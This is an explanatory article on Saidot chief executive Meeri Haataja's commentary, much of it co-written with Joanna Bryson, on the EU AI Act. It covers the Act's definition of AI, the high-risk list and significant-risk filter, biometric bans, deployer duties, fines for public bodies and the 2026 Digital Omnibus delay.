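# Meeri Haataja's views on complying with and implementing the EU AI Act

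## Who Meeri Haataja is and what the AI Act does

Meeri Haataja is the chief executive and co-founder of Saidot, a company in Espoo, Finland, whose software helps organisations track their AI systems and the associated risks. Haataja has commented publicly on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, since shortly after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, co-wrote the most detailed parts of this commentary. The two mostly consider what the law would require of organisations that build or buy AI, and whether the effort is proportionate to the risk.

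Haataja's background is in industry. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard internet research centre that made her an affiliate in 2019, she took a master's degree at the Helsinki School of Economics and started work as a data scientist in telecommunications. She then worked at Accenture's analytics consultancy on large AI programmes for media, telecoms, technology and retail companies. At OP Financial Group, Finland's largest financial services company, she led the AI strategy and the implementation of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. This gave her experience of applying a major EU digital law inside a large firm before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In HNMCP's *Convergence Ep3*, a 2021 podcast from Harvard Law School's negotiation and mediation clinic, Haataja credited the GDPR with drawing her into AI ethics and said she had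 realised how little she understood her own role in the effects of the systems she built.

Haataja then chaired the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme, which delivered its final report in March 2019. There she started a challenge in which more than 70 organisations committed to using AI ethically and to defining their own principles. At the IEEE, the engineers' association that writes many of the world's technical standards, she also chaired a programme to create ethics certificates for AI systems. The certificates covered transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Haataja told the HNMCP podcast that the idea came out of discussions in 2018, when organisations using AI lacked a way to show outsiders what they had invested in making it trustworthy.

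Saidot sells tools for the kind of compliance work that the AI Act demands. Nordic Startup News' *The Slush Chronicles*, an interview with co-founder Veera Siivonen, describes it as a start-up working on "AI compliance and regulations". This gives Haataja practical knowledge of the work and a commercial interest in demand for it. At least one of her arguments matches that interest. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, Haataja and Bryson (2022) predicted that small companies would gain more from technological compliance tools than from ad hoc advice by national authorities, which may well be right. But in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, Haataja and Bryson (2023) opposed several new duties that would presumably have sent more customers to Saidot, so the commercial interest is a poor predictor of their positions.

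### The law in outline

The AI Act is product-safety law applied to AI. The EU has long required manufacturers of goods such as toys and medical devices to meet safety requirements, and to be able to show they have met them, before selling a product. Under the AI Act, companies that make certain AI systems must likewise put each system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on the market. The maker can often carry out this assessment itself, and it remains responsible for the system while it is in use.

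The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in its work. The European Commission gives the example of a company that develops a tool for screening CVs (the provider) and a bank that uses it (the deployer). The 2021 proposal called the deployer a "user", which was easy to confuse with the individual person using the system. A provider based outside the EU that sells an AI system there has the same duties as one based in the EU.

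How much a provider has to do depends on the system's purpose. The same text-sorting technique can be free of new rules when it files incoming email and subject to detailed ones when it ranks job applicants. The Act distinguishes four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans these practices. An example is software that detects employees' emotions at work, unless it serves medical or safety reasons.
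- High risk: the provider may sell the system only if it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. A program that filters job applications belongs here.
- Transparency risk, which the proposal called limited risk: people must be told what they are dealing with. A chatbot has to disclose that it is not a human.
- Minimal risk: the Act adds no obligations. A spam filter is a typical case.

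The high-risk class is where most of the work lies, and a system can enter it in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, or be such a product itself, as some medical software is; Annex I of the Act lists the relevant laws. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, a list of specific uses in eight sensitive areas, among them education, employment, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. (A system within Annex III can still escape the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, an exception that Haataja and Bryson fought while it was in draft.)

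In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission estimates that the Act leaves 85% of AI systems unregulated, a figure that dates from the time of the proposal. In the impact assessment that Haataja and Bryson cite, the Commission expected 5 to 15% of systems to count as high-risk. Both figures predate the spread of general-purpose chatbots, so they probably don't reflect current proportions well.

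Those chatbots run on what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many systems. Sorting systems by purpose works poorly for models with no single purpose, so the final Act has separate rules for the companies that provide them. These providers must document the model, pass technical information to the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model could pose "systemic" risks, for instance by enabling large cyberattacks or escaping human control, its provider must also evaluate it for these risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The Act presumes such risks when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for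 general-purpose models, so Haataja's earliest comments do not discuss them.

### From proposal to current timetable

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the directly elected Parliament then had to agree on the text. The Council settled its position in late 2022. Parliament's two leading committees adopted a heavily amended version in May 2023, and the full chamber voted in June. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research institute, called it imperfect but "a workable, pragmatic compromise". The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

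The versions differ enough that a comment on one can be wrong about another. For example, the Parliament's committees wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, but the final Act requires this only of certain deployers.

Entry into force did not make the rules binding all at once. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

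| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first prohibitions, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; national and EU authorities due to be in place |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules that apply so far |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
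| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I |

The two high-risk dates are recent. Under the original Act, the Annex III requirements would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old Annex III deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force,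 amending the AI Act*). The legislators said that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the date would have raised companies' costs without good cause.

The European Union's amended text also contains a less noticeable exemption that may matter as much as the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore stay on sale, unchanged, well beyond December 2027 without ever undergoing a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

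As of early December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk requirements, which Haataja has written about most, do not.

### The commentary and the drafts it addressed

In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, posted on 27 August 2021, Haataja and Bryson examined the Commission's estimates of what its April 2021 proposal would cost companies. They also responded to a much more pessimistic report from the Center for Data Innovation, which they describe as a high-profile US lobbyist. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, which dates from the same month but appeared only in March 2022, they set out eight points that needed rework and seven ideas worth defending. On the whole, they applauded the proposal.

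The tone changed in Haataja and Bryson's spring 2023 article in the law journal *Amicus Curiae*, which addressed the text that the Parliament's committees had adopted that May. They were open about wanting to influence the coming negotiations. They praised a new right for individuals to complain and the committees' treatment of general-purpose models, but found other changes close to incomprehensible, above all the significant-risk exception.

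On her own, Haataja wrote a 2022 piece for *Wired* about taming ChatGPT, which the 2023 article cites in support of common benchmarks for such models. She also gave several interviews. The *Convergence* conversation came a few weeks after the Commission's proposal, and two more came after the Act entered into force. Audible's *EU's AI Act* (2024), released on 9 August, covered whom the law affects and how to comply. Sama's *Saidot CEO Meeri Haataja* (2024), released on 31 October, was more about where the risks in a company's use of AI come from. "Risk is fine if it's on an acceptable level," Haataja said there, and she sees keeping it at that level as the job of governance. All three joint papers are about drafts of the Act, and everything listed here predates the Digital Omnibus.

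### The 2021 interview

In the HNMCP interview, the host, Oladeji Tiamiyu, asked what led executives to spend money on AI ethics. Haataja answered that, in her experience and in the studies she had read, it was trust, most importantly from customers but also from employees. She considered this a better motive than compliance because a company trying to keep its customers' trust is protecting its ability to do business, which she called a "way more fundamental motivation."

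It is hard to conclude much from this about how companies behave under a law. As Haataja pointed out, no regulation yet required such work in 2021, so compliance could hardly have been the main reason for doing it. Concern for trust also restrains a company only where the people affected can see what it does and go elsewhere. Bank customers sometimes can, but job applicants usually don't know which program sorted their applications and have no say in choosing it. Later in the conversation, though, Haataja suggested that people's trust in a system probably depends on their knowing that experts have reviewed it, so she was not offering trust as a substitute for outside checks.

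Haataja thought transparency has to begin inside the organisation, with the developers and the managers who own the system, because "it's really hard if you don't know what you are accountable for". A business owner can't answer for a system without knowing how it was built and what it decides. Outsiders come next. Users need to know enough to be comfortable that the system works reliably and in their interest, while auditors need enough detail to verify that it does. Haataja did not expect companies to publish their code, but she wanted them to follow open-source developers in showing their work to others, even a small trusted circle, because this brings problems to light sooner. The risk in starting internally is that a company goes no further. Haataja's answer was that openness brings faster feedback, though this probably won't persuade a company that doesn't want to hear about its problems.

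In the conversation, Haataja's first reaction to the Commission's proposal was favourable. She called it "very focused" and liked that it started from particular uses of AI, banning some and requiring a fuller assessment of others, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. This matched her advice to customers, who in her experience tended to see AI risk as "one big mess" and first had to work out which risks applied to them. She also thought organisations could already learn from the text what good practice looked like and how the EU would probably regulate, and she said it had begun to influence those using AI.

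That forecast was good on substance, since the bans and the list of high-risk uses both survived into the final Act. Haataja was less accurate about the timing. Asked what would be different in two years, she guessed that the regulations would be much closer to being in place, but two years later the Parliament was just voting on its draft. An organisation that started preparing for the Annex III requirements when the proposal came out will have had more than six and a half years by the time they apply.

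## Which systems the law should cover

A provider has to meet the AI Act's detailed requirements only if its product counts as an AI system and is high-risk. A company that would rather not comply could try to argue that its product fails one of these tests. Haataja and Bryson wanted to limit both ways of avoiding the requirements, and most of what they wrote about the law's scope follows from this.

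### The definition of AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software that was developed with a technique listed in an annex and that produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. In 2022 Haataja and Bryson argued that the definition should instead depend on what people use a system for. They wanted the Commission to label the list of techniques as indicative, so that the law would equally cover any automated system with similar results.

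Their reason was the incentive that a closed list creates. Suppose two programs rank loan applicants equally well, one using a well-understood technique that is on the list and the other using an obscure technique that is not. A supplier could avoid the compliance work by choosing the obscure program, which regulators would find harder to inspect. Haataja and Bryson thought the law should instead push companies towards technology that easily meets the requirements.

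By 2023 Haataja and Bryson were also warning that each unnecessary duty the Parliament attached to AI gave companies another reason to pretend that their systems were not "intelligent". They asked for "the simplest, broadest definition possible" and wanted the same diligence for any system that might decide something life-changing, whether it used "Excel macros, large language models, or steam-punk clockwork". They argued that if a system might decide with no person present, people should have to check it beforehand and be able to establish afterwards that it decided justly.

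A welfare office might use a spreadsheet macro that adds up an applicant's income and rejects the claim if the total exceeds a threshold. A mistake in one cell could cut off thousands of families, just as a faulty machine-learning model could. Haataja and Bryson would cover the macro because of what it decides. Their approach would classify a huge amount of ordinary software as AI, but software with trivial uses, such as a macro that totals lunch orders, would face no new duties. A stronger objection is that some of the high-risk requirements, such as those on data quality, are poorly suited to a formula typed in by an official. Haataja and Bryson would presumably answer that the requirements should be proportionate. But the result would be a general law on automated decisions, which is broader than the law the legislators set out to write.

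The final Act dropped the list of techniques. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". In *The Brussels Sphinx's Riddle*, a legal analysis of the high-risk rules, Bertolini, Fedorczyk and colleagues (2025) call this definition extremely broad, but it still excludes the macro. An official worked out in advance how to get from an income to a rejection, so the macro does not infer anything, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also state that the Act does not cover every automated decision-making system. If the office replaced its formula with a model fitted to past decisions, the Act would probably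 apply.

Haataja and Bryson got rid of the closed list, but the definition still depends on how a system works. The easiest way to stay outside it is now to use simple, hand-written rules, which regulators can usually inspect without difficulty. This seems much less harmful than the move to obscure technology that Haataja and Bryson feared in 2022, but it doesn't help the family whose claim the macro wrongly rejected.

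The Commission adopted guidelines on the definition of AI in 2025, but financial companies still struggle to tell which of their existing systems count as AI and where one system ends and another begins, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). A company in doubt has an obvious reason to decide that its system isn't AI.

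### The high-risk list

In 2022 Haataja and Bryson included the Commission's risk levels among the ideas worth defending, and wrote that the high-risk list "would be hard to challenge". The Commission had compiled it from a large pool of uses suggested by the Parliament, the standards body ISO and expert groups, among others, and had consulted the public. Haataja and Bryson said the organisations they had spoken to in these areas rarely disputed the classification. The list is also in an annex, which the Commission can amend without reopening the whole law. The Commission expected the list to cover only a small share of AI systems.

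The best argument here is clarity, because a company that makes exam-marking software can look at Annex III and see that it is affected. Haataja and Bryson's report about organisations is weaker evidence. They gave no numbers, and organisations that discuss regulation with the head of an AI governance company are probably more willing than most to be regulated. Consultation shows what people worry about, which is a rough guide to how often systems do harm.

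Bertolini and colleagues see the Commission's power to amend the list as a drawback. They argue that deciding what counts as risky is a political judgement, which the Commission should not make outside the ordinary legislative process. They also point out that complex robots take years to develop, so a product may become high-risk before it is finished. These are real problems, but a list that only a new law could amend would probably be worse in a field that changes this fast.

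### The Parliament's significant-risk filter

In May 2023 the Parliament's committees proposed that a system within Annex III should count as high-risk only if it also posed a "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in some cases to the environment. The provider would judge this itself, considering how severe, intense, probable and lasting the harm might be. If it found no significant risk, it would send the national authority a one-page notification and could put the system on sale straight away. The authority would have three months to object.

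Haataja and Bryson called this procedure "extremely problematic". They thought that, combined with the heavier duties in the same draft, it could turn the Act into a weapon used after the fact against a few hand-picked companies, although the Act was meant to make products safe across the whole market.

They argued first that the filter cast doubt on the legislators' ability to draw up credible categories, because the list was surely already based on plenty of evidence of harm. Bertolini and colleagues, however, find it unclear what evidence or criteria the legislators used, and regard "risk" in the Act as shorthand for a political judgement. They give the example that software that watches for cheating in exams is high-risk however it works, while a mental-health chatbot that talks to users without human oversight may not be.

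Even good evidence about an area would not show that every system in it is dangerous. If studies find that CV-ranking programs discriminate, that is a reason to regulate those programs, but it would be weak evidence about a program that books interviews. Haataja and Bryson could reply that Annex III lists particular uses and not whole sectors, which is true and partly answers the objection. But the entries are broad (one covers systems that analyse and filter job applications), so some harmless programs will fall within them. Haataja and Bryson's own principle of proportionality, that the law should regulate only what is necessary, seems to call for some exemption here. The appeal to evidence is therefore their weakest argument against the filter.

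Their argument about evasion is much stronger. A provider that declares its own system harmless saves the cost of compliance, while other people bear most of the harm if it is wrong. Bertolini and colleagues, who think far less of the list than Haataja and Bryson do, also warn that self-exemption tempts providers to classify borderline systems as safe. Haataja and Bryson were content to let most providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity, but those providers have to document how their systems meet set requirements, and an authority can check this later. Under the Parliament's filter, the provider would have decided whether there were any requirements to meet, and would have had to write only a single page.

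Haataja and Bryson also said that authorities would need significant extra capacity to assess the notifications. They did not estimate how many there would be, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. Their concern looks reasonable in hindsight, since legislators postponed the high-risk requirements in 2026 partly because national authorities were not ready. An understaffed authority would probably have let the three months pass without assessing most notifications.

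### The filter as adopted

The negotiators kept the filter but tied it to particular kinds of task. Under Article 6 of the Act, *Classification Rules for High-risk AI Systems*, a system within Annex III escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This applies if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

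- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An example is a program that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
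- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. (Bertolini and colleagues note that the Italian text of the Act, read literally, leaves profiling systems a way out that the English and German texts close. This may be a translation error.)

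A provider that relies on the filter must document its assessment before putting the system on sale, register the system in an EU database and show authorities the documentation if they ask. The 2026 amendments left these duties in place. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the documentation should describe the system's purpose and explain why the system falls within Annex III, which condition exempts it and why it does no profiling. No authority has to approve the exemption, but one can investigate later, order the provider to comply and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

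The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, but *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, Jones Day, predicts that authorities will use them as a benchmark. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) by the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

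### A hiring tool under the draft guidelines

Suppose a company sells software that extracts each applicant's degrees and past employers from their CV and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. Annex III covers the analysis of job applications, so it covers this tool by default. The European Commission would exempt the tool, reasoning that organising this information does not materially affect who gets selected. The Commission's draft describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, so the drafters themselves may have found the two hard to distinguish. The company would document its reasoning and register the tool, but would not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

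If the company then adds a feature that compares each CV with the job description and shows recruiters the five best matches, the tool becomes high-risk. This is true even though recruiters can overrule the ranking, because the Commission considers whether the output appreciably influences the decision, and recruiters would use the ranking to draw up their shortlist. Scoring an applicant's suitability from personal data would normally also be profiling, which alone rules out the exemption. The company couldn't claim the exemption for the database by presenting it and the ranking as separate modules of one hiring system, because the Commission would assess them together.

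The draft also classifies a number of related tools:

| What the tool does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter supplied | Exempt |
| Decides which qualifications the job needs and writes the description | High-risk |
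| Audits anonymised past hiring decisions for bias | Exempt |
| Looks for deviations from past hiring patterns while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk |
| Finds candidates who match a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk |

Most of these answers seem sensible, but the line between searching and shortlisting is thin. A recruiter who searches for five years' experience gets a list of matching people whether they use the exempt CV database or a sourcing tool, which is high-risk. The sourcing tool in the Commission's example also searches social media and job boards, but it is not obvious why this should decide its classification. Providers could be unsure which kind of tool they sell, and dishonest ones could exploit the ambiguity. DLA Piper makes the related point that a tool marketed as mere support may drive outcomes in practice, especially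 when companies use it at scale or for early filtering.

Haataja and Bryson's worry about evasion therefore still applies, but less strongly. A provider can no longer argue in general terms that harm is unlikely, because the Commission allows no separate assessment of risk outside the four conditions and wants authorities to read them narrowly. Buyers can also look up an exemption in the database, as the Commission encourages. Because tools that score or rank applicants stay high-risk, the adopted filter undermines the list much less than the Parliament's version would have.

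The final text avoids the queue of notifications that Haataja and Bryson expected only because no authority has to review an exemption. Bertolini and colleagues point out that the provider therefore never gets confirmation and may have to redesign a finished product if an authority later disagrees. The Parliament's procedure was arguably better here, since it at least gave the authority a deadline for objecting. There has also been little progress on simplicity. Haataja and Bryson wrote in 2023 that the market "desperately needs clarity", and the Commission's draft explanation of Annex III is about 140 pages long.

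### Prohibited uses

Haataja and Bryson's concern about loopholes extended to the bans. The 2021 proposal prohibited the police from using remote biometric identification in public spaces, which means recognising people by features such as the face or gait, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. But it made exceptions, and in 2022 Haataja and Bryson argued that these would let the police carry on as usual, since kidnappings happen every day, largely because of custody battles, and there are always wanted criminals. They thought terrorism would be a rarer ground only if the law strictly confined it to brief emergencies, and cited the United States in 2021 as evidence that an apparent terrorist emergency can arise even around a transfer of power. They wrote that the Commission should decide whether to prohibit such uses or carefully regulate them.

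This argument is incomplete, because a kidnapping somewhere in the EU does not by itself entitle the police to scan every town square. Whether the exceptions make the ban ineffective depends on whether each search needs its own permission, limited to a particular place, time and purpose, and on how readily the authorities grant it.

A year later the Parliament was pushing for a complete ban in publicly accessible spaces, which Haataja and Bryson called "understandable". They mentioned the sensitivity of biometric data, the potentially uncontrolled power of those who deploy such systems, and the systems' known biases. They also answered the objection that a ban would disadvantage blind people, who might use face recognition to notice friends walking by. They argued that friends could consent to sharing their photos, and that strangers would remain strangers, as they do for everyone else. Haataja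 and Bryson did not object to systems that check a traveller's face against a passport, because the traveller takes part willingly.

The final Article 5 is much narrower than the Parliament's ban. It prohibits remote biometric identification only when the police use it in real time in publicly accessible places, and it allows even this for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of three specific serious crimes;
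- preventing an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying people suspected of certain serious crimes listed in the Act.

A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The permitted systems count as high-risk. So do systems that identify people from recordings or for purposes other than law enforcement, where other laws allow them. Passport checks fall outside the rules on remote identification, as Haataja and Bryson wanted. But if a border gate also compares the traveller's face with a criminal database, the European Commission considers this remote identification.

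The Parliament also lost part of its proposed ban on emotion recognition, a proposal Haataja and Bryson had described as in line with known failings and abuses abroad. The final ban covers workplaces and education but not policing or border control, where such systems are generally high-risk. In 2026 the legislators also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes, filling a gap that Bertolini and colleagues had criticised in 2025.

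On biometric identification, the legislators in effect chose careful regulation, though they still call it a prohibition. The exceptions still include searches for missing people and wanted suspects, the everyday cases that Haataja and Bryson had warned about. The ban will therefore restrain the police only as far as the approving authorities are willing to refuse their requests.

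## Who should carry the duties: providers, deployers and makers of general-purpose models

In their 2022 paper, Haataja and Bryson wrote that "no end user can take full responsibility" for judging whether a complex AI product deserves trust, because that would require a good view of how the product works and the technical skill to understand it. They therefore supported the Commission's choice to put the Act's duties on providers and deployers, even if this meant telling end users somewhat less.

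The argument works well for hiring. An applicant turned down by a ranking program sees only their own rejection. If the program marks down older people, this shows only across hundreds of applications. The applicant can't see the others, so technical training wouldn't help much.

Responsibility has to be split because the organisation that uses an AI system often did not build it. Haataja and Bryson cited a 2020 survey for the European Commission in which 60 percent of organisations reported buying ready-made AI software or systems. The supplier understands the program, while the buyer knows whom it affects and how. The 2021 proposal required deployers to monitor their systems and report risks, and providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems performed after sale. Haataja and Bryson expected contracts to reinforce this, with providers restricting customers to agreed uses and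 requiring them to oversee the system properly.

### An employer that buys a recruitment tool

In 2023 Haataja and Bryson used the example of an employer buying a recruitment tool to show how much the Parliament's committees wanted to add to deployers' duties. The table compares their account of the committees' text with the current law, as set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It assumes that the tool is high-risk and the employer is a private company that provides no public services.

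| Duty of the employer | Parliament's committees, 2023 | Current Act |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions, oversee and monitor the tool, keep its logs | Yes | Yes |
| Tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system | Yes | Yes |
| Offer a procedure for complaints and redress | Yes | No |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before use | Yes | No |
| Involve stakeholders, such as equality bodies and data protection agencies, in the assessment | Yes | No |
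| Notify the national authority before use | Yes | No |
| Deal with workers' representatives | Consult them to reach an agreement | Inform them, if the tool will be used on workers |

Haataja and Bryson thought it logical to inform applicants and handle their complaints, as long as the cost was proportionate to the possible harm. They objected to most of the other duties. Hiring changes people's lives whether or not a computer is involved, so they saw no sense in requiring a rights assessment only when an employer uses AI. They had the same objection to requiring worker consultation only for AI. They called consultation excellent practice and suggested it may explain why AI tends to raise wages in Germany. But German law requires it for much more than AI, and they wanted such rules to stay in labour law. Applying them only to AI would also give employers a reason to deny using it.

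Their evidence that AI improves hiring is thin. Several sources had told them that personnel departments used it to get around their own biases and find overlooked candidates, but nobody would say so on the record. They also called it a triumph of advance auditing that Amazon caught a fault in its recruitment system before putting it to use. If anything, that example supports checking a tool before use, but Amazon was testing software it had built itself, and the Act requires providers to do such checks anyway.

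There is a good case for giving the buyer some duties too, because, as Haataja and Bryson conceded, the possible harms depend on the particular use. Suppose a provider tested its ranking tool on graduates applying for office jobs, and a customer uses it to hire warehouse workers, many of whom write in their second language. The provider may never have looked for the resulting errors. Automation also spreads mistakes more widely than human prejudice usually does. Recruiters disagree about some candidates, so a person whom one rejects may get a job through another, but employers who all use the same program may all reject that person.

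Haataja and Bryson held that the Act should add only burdens relevant to AI. These problems are specific enough to automated hiring to meet that test, so a short assessment of whether the tool suits this employer's applicants would be easy to defend. The Parliament's version went much further, and a tool with 1,000 corporate customers would have needed 1,000 rights assessments, each with its own consultation. Haataja and Bryson feared that such duties would raise costs enormously and make organisations less likely to comply, and they asked the legislators to publish an estimate of the effects.

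### The assessment as adopted

The final Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from fewer deployers. *Article 27*, in the 2024 text published by the European Commission, limits the duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. *Recital 96*, in the preamble to the same text, links public services to areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing.

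A deployer in one of these groups has to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to the national authority on a standard form. It may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one by the provider, which removes much of the duplication that worried Haataja and Bryson. Since the 2026 amendments, it may also refer to its data protection assessment, which the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data, instead of repeating it.

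A town council that buys the recruitment tool must therefore carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain that buys it need not, even if it screens a hundred times as many applicants. Taken literally, Article 27 also covers a private hospital that uses the tool to hire cleaners. People often can't go elsewhere for public services, which is a reason to expect more of public bodies, but this matters less in recruitment. Under Haataja and Bryson's standard of proportionality, the burden should depend on the size of the risk rather than, as here, on the type of employer.

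Ordinary employers still have duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and make sure any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the tool poses a risk, they must stop using it and inform both the authority and the provider or distributor. In the warehouse example, the duty on input data might address part of the problem.

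### Complaints and participation

Haataja and Bryson changed their minds about whether individuals should be able to complain about harm from AI. The 2021 proposal gave individuals no way to do so, and in 2022 they said this choice "seems logical", because end users lack the information and skills to evaluate whether a system conforms to the law. A year later they welcomed the Parliament's new right to complain as "long awaited by many (including us)".

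The 2022 argument was about knowledge, not cost, so proportionality doesn't reconcile the two statements. The argument was also weak. A patient can report a side effect without knowing how the drug works, and a complaint about AI likewise only gives the authority a reason to investigate. Haataja and Bryson had partly accepted this in 2022, when they wanted providers and deployers to open feedback channels for end users and expected authorities to do something similar. The Parliament also combined the right to complain with a right to an explanation of the decision, which would narrow the gap in knowledge. The 2023 position is better, and it fits their 2022 recommendations more closely than their 2022 reasoning did.

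Both rights survived in some form. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority, so a trade union could complain on behalf of rejected applicants. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of a decision that significantly harmed them and the role a high-risk system played in it. For compensation, Haataja and Bryson relied on a separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. A rejected applicant who wants damages must use other laws, such as those against discrimination.

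Their two positions on stakeholder participation are easier to reconcile. In 2022 they criticised the proposal because companies could keep developing high-risk systems without any representation of the people affected. In 2023 they called compulsory consultation for every deployment "clearly overly demanding", and warned that it might lead to successful challenges in court. But they had already said in 2022 that participation must be proportionate, and their main suggestion then was to involve affected communities in the Act's governance, for example in writing technical standards. One consultation on a standard can improve many products, whereas separate consultations for every deployment of the same recruitment tool would mostly repeat each other and would probably overwhelm the equality bodies.

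A middle course would have been to make the provider consult affected people once, while designing the tool. Haataja and Bryson did not propose this in 2023, although it would have answered their earlier criticism at much lower cost. The final Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct that promote participation in design, and Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone. Participation therefore remains voluntary, in what Haataja and Bryson called "the ethics space".

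### Fines for public bodies

In 2022 Haataja and Bryson called it "simply unacceptable" that member states could exempt public authorities from fines. Many of the prohibited and high-risk uses are in the public sector, including policing, welfare and border control, so they thought the exemption would undermine the law's credibility. They also considered it unfair to private suppliers. If a welfare office fails to oversee a system properly, incidents become more likely, but only the company that sold the system would risk a fine. For similar reasons they wanted the national supervisory authorities to be independent.

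The legislators kept the exemption. Article 99(8) of the Osborne Clarke text lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined, so a state could presumably choose not to fine them at all. A supplier can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The EU was stricter with its own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine up to €1.5 million for a prohibited use and €750,000 for other breaches.

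Haataja and Bryson's point about incentives seems right, at least in countries that put nothing in place of fines. The prospect of a fine gives managers a reason to pay for oversight before any harm occurs. Authorities can also issue warnings or order an office to stop using a system, but an order usually comes after the harm. One could still defend the exemption because a fine on a welfare office moves public money from one budget to another and may hurt the people who depend on the office.

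Article 99 leaves a further gap that they could not have foreseen. It sets fines for breaches of deployers' general duties under Article 26 but does not mention the rights assessment required by Article 27. The penalty for skipping that assessment, a duty that falls largely on public bodies, therefore depends mostly on national law.

### Who answers for a general-purpose model

Many recruitment tools now run on a model that another company trained. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) distinguishes four roles in this supply chain: the company that provides the model, the one that fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task), the one that builds it into a product, and the deployer. A software company that adapts a model to rank CVs may well fill the second and third roles.

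The Council and the Parliament disagreed about who should carry the duties. According to Haataja and Bryson, the Council wanted to classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if someone could use it for a high-risk purpose, which would cover every truly general-purpose system. A chatbot's maker would have to prepare for uses in hiring, credit and policing without knowing whether any customer planned them. Under the Parliament's text, anyone who modified a general-purpose system so that it became part of a high-risk system would become the provider of the high-risk system. Haataja and Bryson preferred the Parliament's approach because they believed the severity of a general-purpose system's risks depends on how it is used.

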